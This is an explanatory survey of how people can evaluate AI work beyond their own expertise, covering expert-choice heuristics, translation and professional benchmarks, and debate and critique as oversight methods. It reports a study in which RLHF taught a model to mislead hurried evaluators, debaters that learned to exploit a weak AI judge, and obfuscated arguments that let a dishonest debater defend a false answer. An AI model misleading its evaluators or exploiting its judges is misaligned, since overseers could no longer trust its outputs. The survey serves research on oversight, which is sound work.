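A clerk who knows no medicine can count how many of each doctor's patients recover. The comparison has to allow for some doctors seeing sicker people, but the clerk doesn't need to know why a treatment works. This weakens Plato's claim that only someone with medical knowledge can tell whether a treatment was right. His argument is stronger when somebody has to judge a single piece of advice before anyone has acted on it.

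### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree about a subject the novice can't assess. He lists five kinds of indirect evidence the novice might use. Each kind changes when the expert is a machine.

A novice can judge two experts partly by how they argue. Even a novice who doesn't understand the arguments may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He trusts quick and smooth replies much less, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. A language model can answer any objection immediately and in good prose, whether or not it is right, so a novice can learn very little from its performance in a debate unless they can check some of its statements.

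Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the expert endorses this claim, its probability rises to 80%. A second, equally good expert who reaches the same view independently raises it to 94%. Someone who repeats whatever the first expert says leaves it at 80%. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. If those chances of agreeing are 90% and 60%, the probability rises from 80% to 86%.

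Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit, because a follower who chose a guru after seeing many of the guru's predictions come true gives a novice some evidence about the guru. But copies of an AI model make no such choice, so a thousand copies that give the same answer provide little more evidence than one. Goel and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

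Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent. According to Goldman, they are only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award them, so other evidence must eventually establish who is an expert. A machine's closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark score. A medical degree is a good sign partly because people who pass the exams can usually do related things the exams don't test, but machines' abilities are less even. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology in English–Turkish scientific texts, although the best systems now beat human translators in many general comparisons.

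Goldman also recommends asking what an expert stands to gain. He cites a review of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. The company that sells a machine profits from it and also decides which answers to reward in training. If it rewards answers that customers like, the machine may learn to please them. A novice can often find out who pays a human expert, but it is much harder to find out what a company rewarded during training.

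Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. His example is a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can assess the prediction now, but anyone in the city will be able to check it on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if a novice never learns how they do it. A juror can't test a witness this way during a trial, but anyone can easily test a machine by giving it 10,000 old questions overnight, as long as the answers were not in its training data.

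Of the five kinds of evidence, only the track record clearly improves when the expert is a machine. But a novice can check a track record only on questions whose answers eventually become obvious to them, and "Is this a good constitution?" may never have such an answer. A record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of performance on another kind unless the two are similar, and it may take an expert to tell whether they are.

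### What critics and coaches know

People can recognise skills they don't have, and some jobs depend on this. Film critics review films they could not have directed, gymnastics judges mark somersaults they could not perform, and coaches train runners much faster than they are.

In sport, the gap between judge and performer is mostly physical. A gymnastics judge can recognise a clean landing or a bent knee without having a gymnast's strength or balance. With a legal brief or a treatment plan, the gap is in knowledge, which the judge needs to evaluate the work. Sport is therefore a poor guide to how well people could judge a machine that knows more than they do.

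Critics and editors can judge work that is better than they could produce themselves. They have compared thousands of works, and they only have to find faults, while the writer has to avoid them all. An editor can see that a chapter drags without knowing how to fix it.

For some kinds of work, the audience's reaction is part of what makes the work good. A joke that nobody laughs at has failed, even if an expert admires its construction. If a machine wrote funnier jokes than any comedian, people could easily tell. Medical advice is different because a patient may be delighted with harmful advice.

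People should therefore be fairly good at judging superhuman songs or stories, at least by how much today's audiences enjoy them. They will be worse at judging advice whose value depends on facts they don't know. A lot of professional work calls for both kinds of judgement. Any reader can tell whether a translation is pleasant to read, but only someone who knows both languages can tell whether it means the same as the original.

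### What stands behind a chess engine's move

Coaches can also use a stopwatch to check whether a change to a runner's stride has made the runner slower, so neither coach nor runner has to rely on an opinion about what a good stride looks like.

Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that chess programs have a similar check. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. For decades, grandmasters could have ranked such programs well by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the ones that win. Today, if a leading program makes a move that looks wrong to a grandmaster, people assume that the grandmaster has missed something, because the program wins its games.

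The results support trust in the program more than in any particular move. A program can win despite a bad move, and the consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero showed that strong programs sometimes misjudge positions badly. The record only justifies expecting the program to be right more often than the grandmaster when they disagree. Huyen similarly says in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that the outcome of a chess game is easier to judge than the strength of one move.

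Manheim contrasts chess with medicine. If a program finds a tumour that no radiologist can see, a later diagnosis can still prove it right, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will go back and compare. Treatments are harder to check, because if the program recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they won't prescribe it and nobody will see what it would have done. Manheim concludes that in such cases we could not tell that the program was better.

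A hospital could compare a program's treatments with its doctors' by running a trial. It could assign patients at random to one or the other and count how many recover, which, like the result of a chess game, would not depend on human judgement of the choices made. If 70% recover with the doctors' treatment and 75% with the program's, the trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human judgement could still prevent the trial, because an ethics committee would have to approve treatments that its own medical members think are wrong.

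Many plans can't be tested against the alternatives. When a country adopts one pension reform, nobody finds out what would have happened under the plan it rejected. If a machine proposed the reform, people can judge its advice only by its record on other questions and by its reasons, as far as they can understand them.

### Translations that seemed as good as a person's

Translation is a good case for studying how reliable human judgement remains as machines improve, because researchers have kept measuring this. A text can be translated correctly in many ways, so they usually ask people to rate the translations.

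In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their program had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences, with no significant difference between the program and professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience judge the same translations. Half compared the English versions with the Chinese original and chose the one that expressed its meaning better. The others saw only the English and chose the better text. Every rater judged both single sentences and whole articles. The table shows how often they preferred each version, leaving out ties.

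| What the raters judged | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of the English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Even professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the meaning of single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they could read the whole article. In an article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the program used three names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that the name changes, so part of the supposed parity came from how little of the text the raters could see.

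The result for the meaning of whole articles is weaker than it would be with 178 independent choices. The choices came from four people who rated the same 50 articles, but the significance test assumes they are independent. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly to moderately (kappa between 0.13 and 0.32). The preference for the human translators' English is much clearer.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examined how expertise affects judgements of translations. It used texts from WMT, an annual translation contest, with ten translations of each, some of them by humans. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 6, with the original and the surrounding text in view. Another group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor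 ones, and 25 for a badly garbled segment. The table gives some results for 2,000 segments translated from Chinese into English.

| Version | Rank in the contest | Crowdworkers' rating | Professionals' rating | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human translation B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
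| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The contest had ranked a human translation last, while the professionals put both human translations first. The contest's ranking came from crowdworkers who compared each version with another English translation and not with the Chinese, so expertise was not the only difference. The two columns of ratings are a fairer comparison. Here the crowdworkers put a program first, and their scores for all ten versions lay within 0.28 points of each other. (There were three professional ratings per segment and only one from a crowdworker, which also made the professionals' averages steadier.)

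For English to German, one of the human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. It came last in the contest and fifth with the crowdworkers, but the professionals put it third, ahead of every program. Freitag and colleagues think inexperienced raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. If so, such raters would also mark down a machine that translated more freely and better than people do.

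The professionals may have favoured their own profession's style, but that can't explain most of the gap. In German, programs lost about four times as many points as people for mistranslations, and a second translator can check whether a marked word is wrong.

Small differences between programs were much harder to measure. For Chinese, the strictest professional averaged 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50, while the best and worst programs were 0.82 points apart. The study could still rank the programs because every rater scored all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater was strict with all of them. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take about 950 ratings per version for German and 3,720 for Chinese.

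### When raters began to prefer the machine

By 2025, raters often preferred machine translations to human ones even under these stricter conditions. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best program in 14 pairs. The organisers hired professional annotators, used whole documents and selected difficult texts where they could, so the weaknesses of the 2018 study don't explain the result.

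This is direct evidence that people can prefer a machine's work to that of human professionals. It is weaker evidence that the machines were better than the best translators, because any comparison with a human baseline depends on who produced the human versions and how much time and money they had.

*REBEAL* (2026) claims more broadly in its subtitle that human references are "no longer the best translation" and that metrics do not detect this. Many automatic metrics score a translation by its similarity to a human one, so they can penalise a program for improving on it. Automatic scoring can also overrate a program. In the 2025 contest, it put a program called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

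Human raters are also a fairly unreliable standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among people who marked errors in translations. On some tasks, language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a family of translation models, compared its own judge model with ten annotators on data from the 2026 contest. The judge model scored 59.9%, above seven of the ten annotators and above the human average of 54.7%. These results suggest that a model can replace a typical annotator, but they don't show that it notices errors that all the annotators miss, because the models were compared only with human ratings.

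*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a judge model's ranking of several kinds of human translation. The ranking may reflect how polished the translations are. Or it may reflect a bias towards translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine translations do, and against the freer choices of someone who translates from scratch. Freitag and colleagues suspected the same bias in crowdworkers. Only human judgements can show which explanation is right, so skilled raters are still needed.

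### Doctors and other professionals as judges

Doctors who judge medical advice have to rely on their own knowledge, whereas translators can compare a translation with the original text. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model then graded answers against these criteria. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers themselves, in some cases by trying to improve answers from its models. The physicians raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from April 2025 models.

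Doctors as a group could still judge the answers, since doctors had written the criteria by which the newer answers did well. They could describe what a good answer should contain even when an individual doctor could not improve on the one in front of them. The scoring may also have been unfair to doctors. A doctor who cuts a long answer down to the three things a frightened patient needs to know may lose marks for everything left out. A model also gets no marks for a useful insight that none of the doctors who wrote the criteria had thought of.

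OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) extends the comparison to 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience set the tasks and produced the human versions. Other members of the same occupation compared these with machine versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2, and both companies have released stronger models since.

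The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that one version really is better in each comparison and that graders make mistakes independently, this implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A program whose work was better on every task would therefore win only about 82% of its comparisons. A program that was better on exactly half of the tasks would still win about half of its comparisons, however many random mistakes the graders made.

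A preference that the graders share can shift the result. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy. Clear layout has value, but if most graders let it outweigh a hard-to-find mistake in a spreadsheet, hiring more graders won't correct the result. The graders also saw only the finished document, not what happened to a client who relied on it.

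### Limited time and fluent answers

Some failures of judgement are well understood but expensive to fix. Professionals can replace crowdworkers, as long as there are professionals who know enough, and thousands of extra ratings can reveal a small difference between two programs. Lack of time is harder to deal with when the work is fluent, because the fluency can mislead every hurried rater in the same way, so collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error.

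Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Anyone can recognise gibberish at a glance, but checking whether a coherent summary is accurate may require reading the book. If that takes eight hours and the judge has ten minutes, they can assess only what is visible in the summary itself, such as its clarity and consistency, even if they were asked to judge its accuracy. Mistakes also become harder to find as they become rarer, so better work can take longer to check.

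Length can have a similar effect. Huyen cites an experiment in which two AI judges preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. Another study found that people also favour longer answers, though much less strongly than AI judges do.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after it is trained to win approval. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains chatbots on people's preferences. Evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions about a long text, or to programming problems, were correct. The researchers knew which answers were correct. After the training, evaluators approved more answers, although the model had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers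 they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

These evaluators worked under a tight time limit, and people with a whole day per answer would presumably have accepted fewer mistakes. But the increase means that a developer who trains a model on evaluators' approval has to measure the evaluators' error rate again after training.

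## Helping people check work by critique and debate

The evaluators in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues had a few minutes to judge a whole program or a long text, and they often accepted wrong answers. That might have been enough time if somebody had pointed to the faulty line. Critique and debate use AI systems to find that line, so a person who can't judge the whole work only has to judge one claimed flaw.

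### One step in a long proof

Suppose a 300-page proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few values will probably believe it. A critic points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The judge can confirm this with one multiplication, without reading the rest of the proof.

The claim is therefore false, but the theorem may still be true and the proof may be easy to repair. The author could reply that the proof uses the claim only for n below 40. If the critic then quotes a line on page 230 that uses it for n = 40, the judge can check that line too.

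The judge learns much less if the critic finds no mistake, since even a mistake that is easy to confirm can go unnoticed for years, as the Heartbleed bug did.

Some steps use terms the judge has never seen. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar field. One AI system claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and another replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference. The judge may be able to check it by logic alone, just as anyone can tell that if every glorp has exactly one flim, two flims of the same glorp must be identical. The critic can't keep moving to other steps, because it named the first mistake at the start. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and leave open whether people can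 reliably check statements they don't understand.

### Decomposition, critique and debate

Task decomposition divides the work into parts small enough to check. If a book takes eight hours to read, 48 people could each read for ten minutes and note what happens in their part. Someone else could then compare a summary of the book with the notes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this approach as "factored cognition". In a related method, amplification, an AI system answers the subquestions and a person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result so that it learns to answer the whole question directly. Decomposition fails when someone must see two parts together to notice a mistake, such as an alibi in chapter 2 that contradicts chapter 30.

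With critique, a model reads the finished work and lists specific faults, and a person decides which are real. The person doesn't have to divide up the task, but relies on the critic to find the faults and may accept an invented fault as real.

Debate adds an opponent who can reply to the critic. In the version by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

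*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

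The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, so an honest opponent can refute it with a single fact that contradicts it. This claim may be true in some subjects and not in others.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised debate judged by a computer program instead of a human. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle harder questions as the debaters take more turns.

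| What happens before the judge decides | Class of problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nobody speaks | P (problems the judge can solve alone) |
| One system offers evidence | NP (problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate) |
| One system offers evidence and another objects | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP |
| The systems alternate for a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether Black wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

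Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute about a calculation too long to repeat. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater claims 26. It has to say how many are in each half, and it claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The opponent picks the upper half, where the count is false, and the first debater has to divide that half again. After six divisions, they might disagree only about whether 91 is prime, and the judge can work out that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 divisions would be enough.

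The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the question is precise enough for a program to process. But human judges have prior beliefs and get tired, and many of the questions people ask are vague. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges.

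### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which is long and has a few fatal flaws that neither side can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

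Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that RSA-2048 is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one is false could factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

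A judge might learn to distrust this kind of argument about primes. Barnes and Christiano found the problem harder to avoid in physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks supporting claims that sound reasonable and that each have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If ten such claims are independent, at least one is almost certainly false, and the debater can use them to defend the wrong answer without knowing where the flaw is.

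Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. The judge has a 2% chance of checking the step that contains the mistake. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to justify it in steps that a layperson can check. A radiologist who has seen thousands of X-rays could easily be in this position.

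### Betting on where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

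Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, and both systems can determine that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and challenges the 90% as too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. Nine gains of 0.1 cancel one loss of 0.9, so on average the prover gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can protect itself this way, on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

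An honest prover needs a stable argument in which it can answer every subquestion correctly. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims don't overturn its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how fragile the argument is.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being right, ρ is 1,000, because one wrong step breaks it. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions with many independent pieces of evidence than to long chains of deduction. When a correct argument is too fragile, the estimator can defeat it by doubting many subclaims a little. The judge then rejects a true answer,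 which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider safer than accepting a false one.

The method could also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further stage. If ρ is 4 and there are five stages, the guaranteed reward is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, which would be a weak training signal. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected.

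### Experiments with critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had deliberately made misleading. But the models seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence that a summary is good.

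*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. The paper reports that reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

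Both results show that people recognise flaws they would otherwise have missed. However, the people in these experiments could read the texts and understand the programs, and they lacked time and attention more than ability.

### Judges who lack information

Debate is hard to test on questions that are beyond the judges, because the researchers need to know the right answers. Many researchers have instead given the debaters information that they keep from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), human judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Human debaters who had the story argued for two different answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time.

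The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time with an adviser, 10 percentage points less than with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

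*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Software checked the debaters' quotations, so debaters could not make them up, though they could still mislead judges about what a passage meant.

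Parrish and colleagues, however, found that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Consultancy is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time if the adviser is wrong half the time, but 95% of the time if the adviser is right 95% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person who asks a chatbot for advice is in a consultancy. How much a debate would help that person depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

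### Judges who lack knowledge or skill

Debate has done less well when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges on a range of tasks. Debate was better than consultancy, but without hidden information it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A later experiment, which Carro and colleagues also cite, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

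Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in several experiments. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. In every debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after the debate or consultancy.

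| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, majority vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people was statistically significant, but they started below 50%, and their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. These judges finished about 9 points ahead of those in the consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so it could also be due to chance.

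Voting looks more promising. Weighting votes by each person's confidence raised the final accuracy to 65.3%. Confident judgements were also more reliable: when people judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those given a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so relying on them would leave most questions unanswered. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve accuracy any further.

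Most of these judges lacked facts that they could have looked up, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges who have all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. That case is harder, and it matters most if machines become much better at reasoning than people.

Persuasiveness can help or harm the judge. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. If two debaters are equally persuasive, the evidence may still decide the outcome. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges with a single adviser agreed more often when the adviser was stronger, and their accuracy fell.

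Debate protects the judge only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. If a false answer fits a belief the judge already holds, more persuasive debaters could make the judge more likely to accept it. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that trained models to debate before a weaker AI judge. The training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

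### A benchmark without an answer key

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses critique to compare models on questions that have no trusted answer. An answer counts as correct if no critic can prove an error in it within fixed limits on time and effort. A critic has to point to something a judge can check without verifying the whole answer, such as a counterexample or a wrong step. People rule only on disputed errors.

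First, one model writes a question and answers it. A second model can object that the answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous, and a successful objection removes the question. Otherwise, the second model gives its own answer, which the first model either accepts or criticises. The two can debate the criticism for up to five turns each. Other models then vote, and a person decides if the vote isn't unanimous.

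To turn the results into scores, Marro and colleagues estimate a strength s for each model and a difficulty d for each question, with

chance that an answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Richie and colleagues used this curve for their simulated annotators. Under it, a model whose strength equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The difficulties come from the results, so nobody has to judge in advance how hard a question is.

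Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each area. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8. The other three strong models' answers to GPT-5.2's questions survived 84% to 93% of the time, while the four weak models' answers survived at most 9% of the time.

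The human adjudicators had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tools, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on 186 disputed claims, or roughly half an hour each. Only 61 of these claims came from the main experiment, and the rest from preliminary runs and earlier attempts to write valid questions.

The models' scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order) with their results on three mathematics competitions from 2025. These correlations are high partly because the models form two very unequal groups. On one of the competitions, the four strong models scored 89% to 96% and the four weak ones 6% to 20%. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can tell strong models from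 weak ones, but there is little evidence that it can rank the strongest models, which a benchmark beyond human ability would have to do.

### What survival is worth

An answer can survive critique because it is correct or because the critic missed its error. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and critics never succeed against a correct one. If the critics expose 90% of the wrong answers, 73% of the answers survive, and 96% of the survivors are correct. If weaker critics expose only 20% of the wrong answers, the model looks better because 94% of its answers survive, but only 74% of those are correct.

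In the main experiment, the models gave 1,819 answers to valid questions. The model that wrote the question accepted 1,201 of these answers without objection, and no other critic examined them. Nearly two thirds of the answers therefore counted as correct on one model's judgement, and that model might have made the same mistake as the model that answered. Goel and colleagues found that such shared mistakes are common.

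The method also needs a subject in which critics can point to errors. A false lemma may have a counterexample and a faulty program may fail a test, but no single line proves that a constitution is bad or a novel is dull. Marro and colleagues limit their claims accordingly and acknowledge that an answer may survive today's critics but fail against later ones.

They also asked whether people could still settle disputes between models much more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly, so they replaced the human adjudicators with weak models. GPT-3.5 agreed with the people on 93% of the disputed claims, and the eight models agreed with them on 87% to 93%. Replacing the people's decisions with a model's hardly changed the rankings.

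This supports the idea that judging a claimed error takes less skill than solving the problem. But 93% of the 61 claims is 57, and changing the other four decisions could hardly affect rankings based on 1,897 results. Some of the disputes may also have been easy, because a claim went to a person even if all the models upheld it and differed only on the subcategory, such as "correct" or "partly correct". The adjudicators could also use language models, which may have raised the agreement further.

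GPT-3.5 may also be a poor substitute for an outmatched person. It learned from much of the same kind of text as the stronger models, whereas people have different habits and blind spots. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates on the same topics made people more accurate but several AI judges less accurate. Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, which may explain part of the difference.

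*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who measured how often a weaker system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became rarer in all four games as the stronger system improved.

Researchers could measure what share of errors critics miss by planting errors in correct answers. If critics found 45 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind would be about 90%. But the people who plant the errors have to understand them, and a much stronger model might make mistakes that are harder to find.
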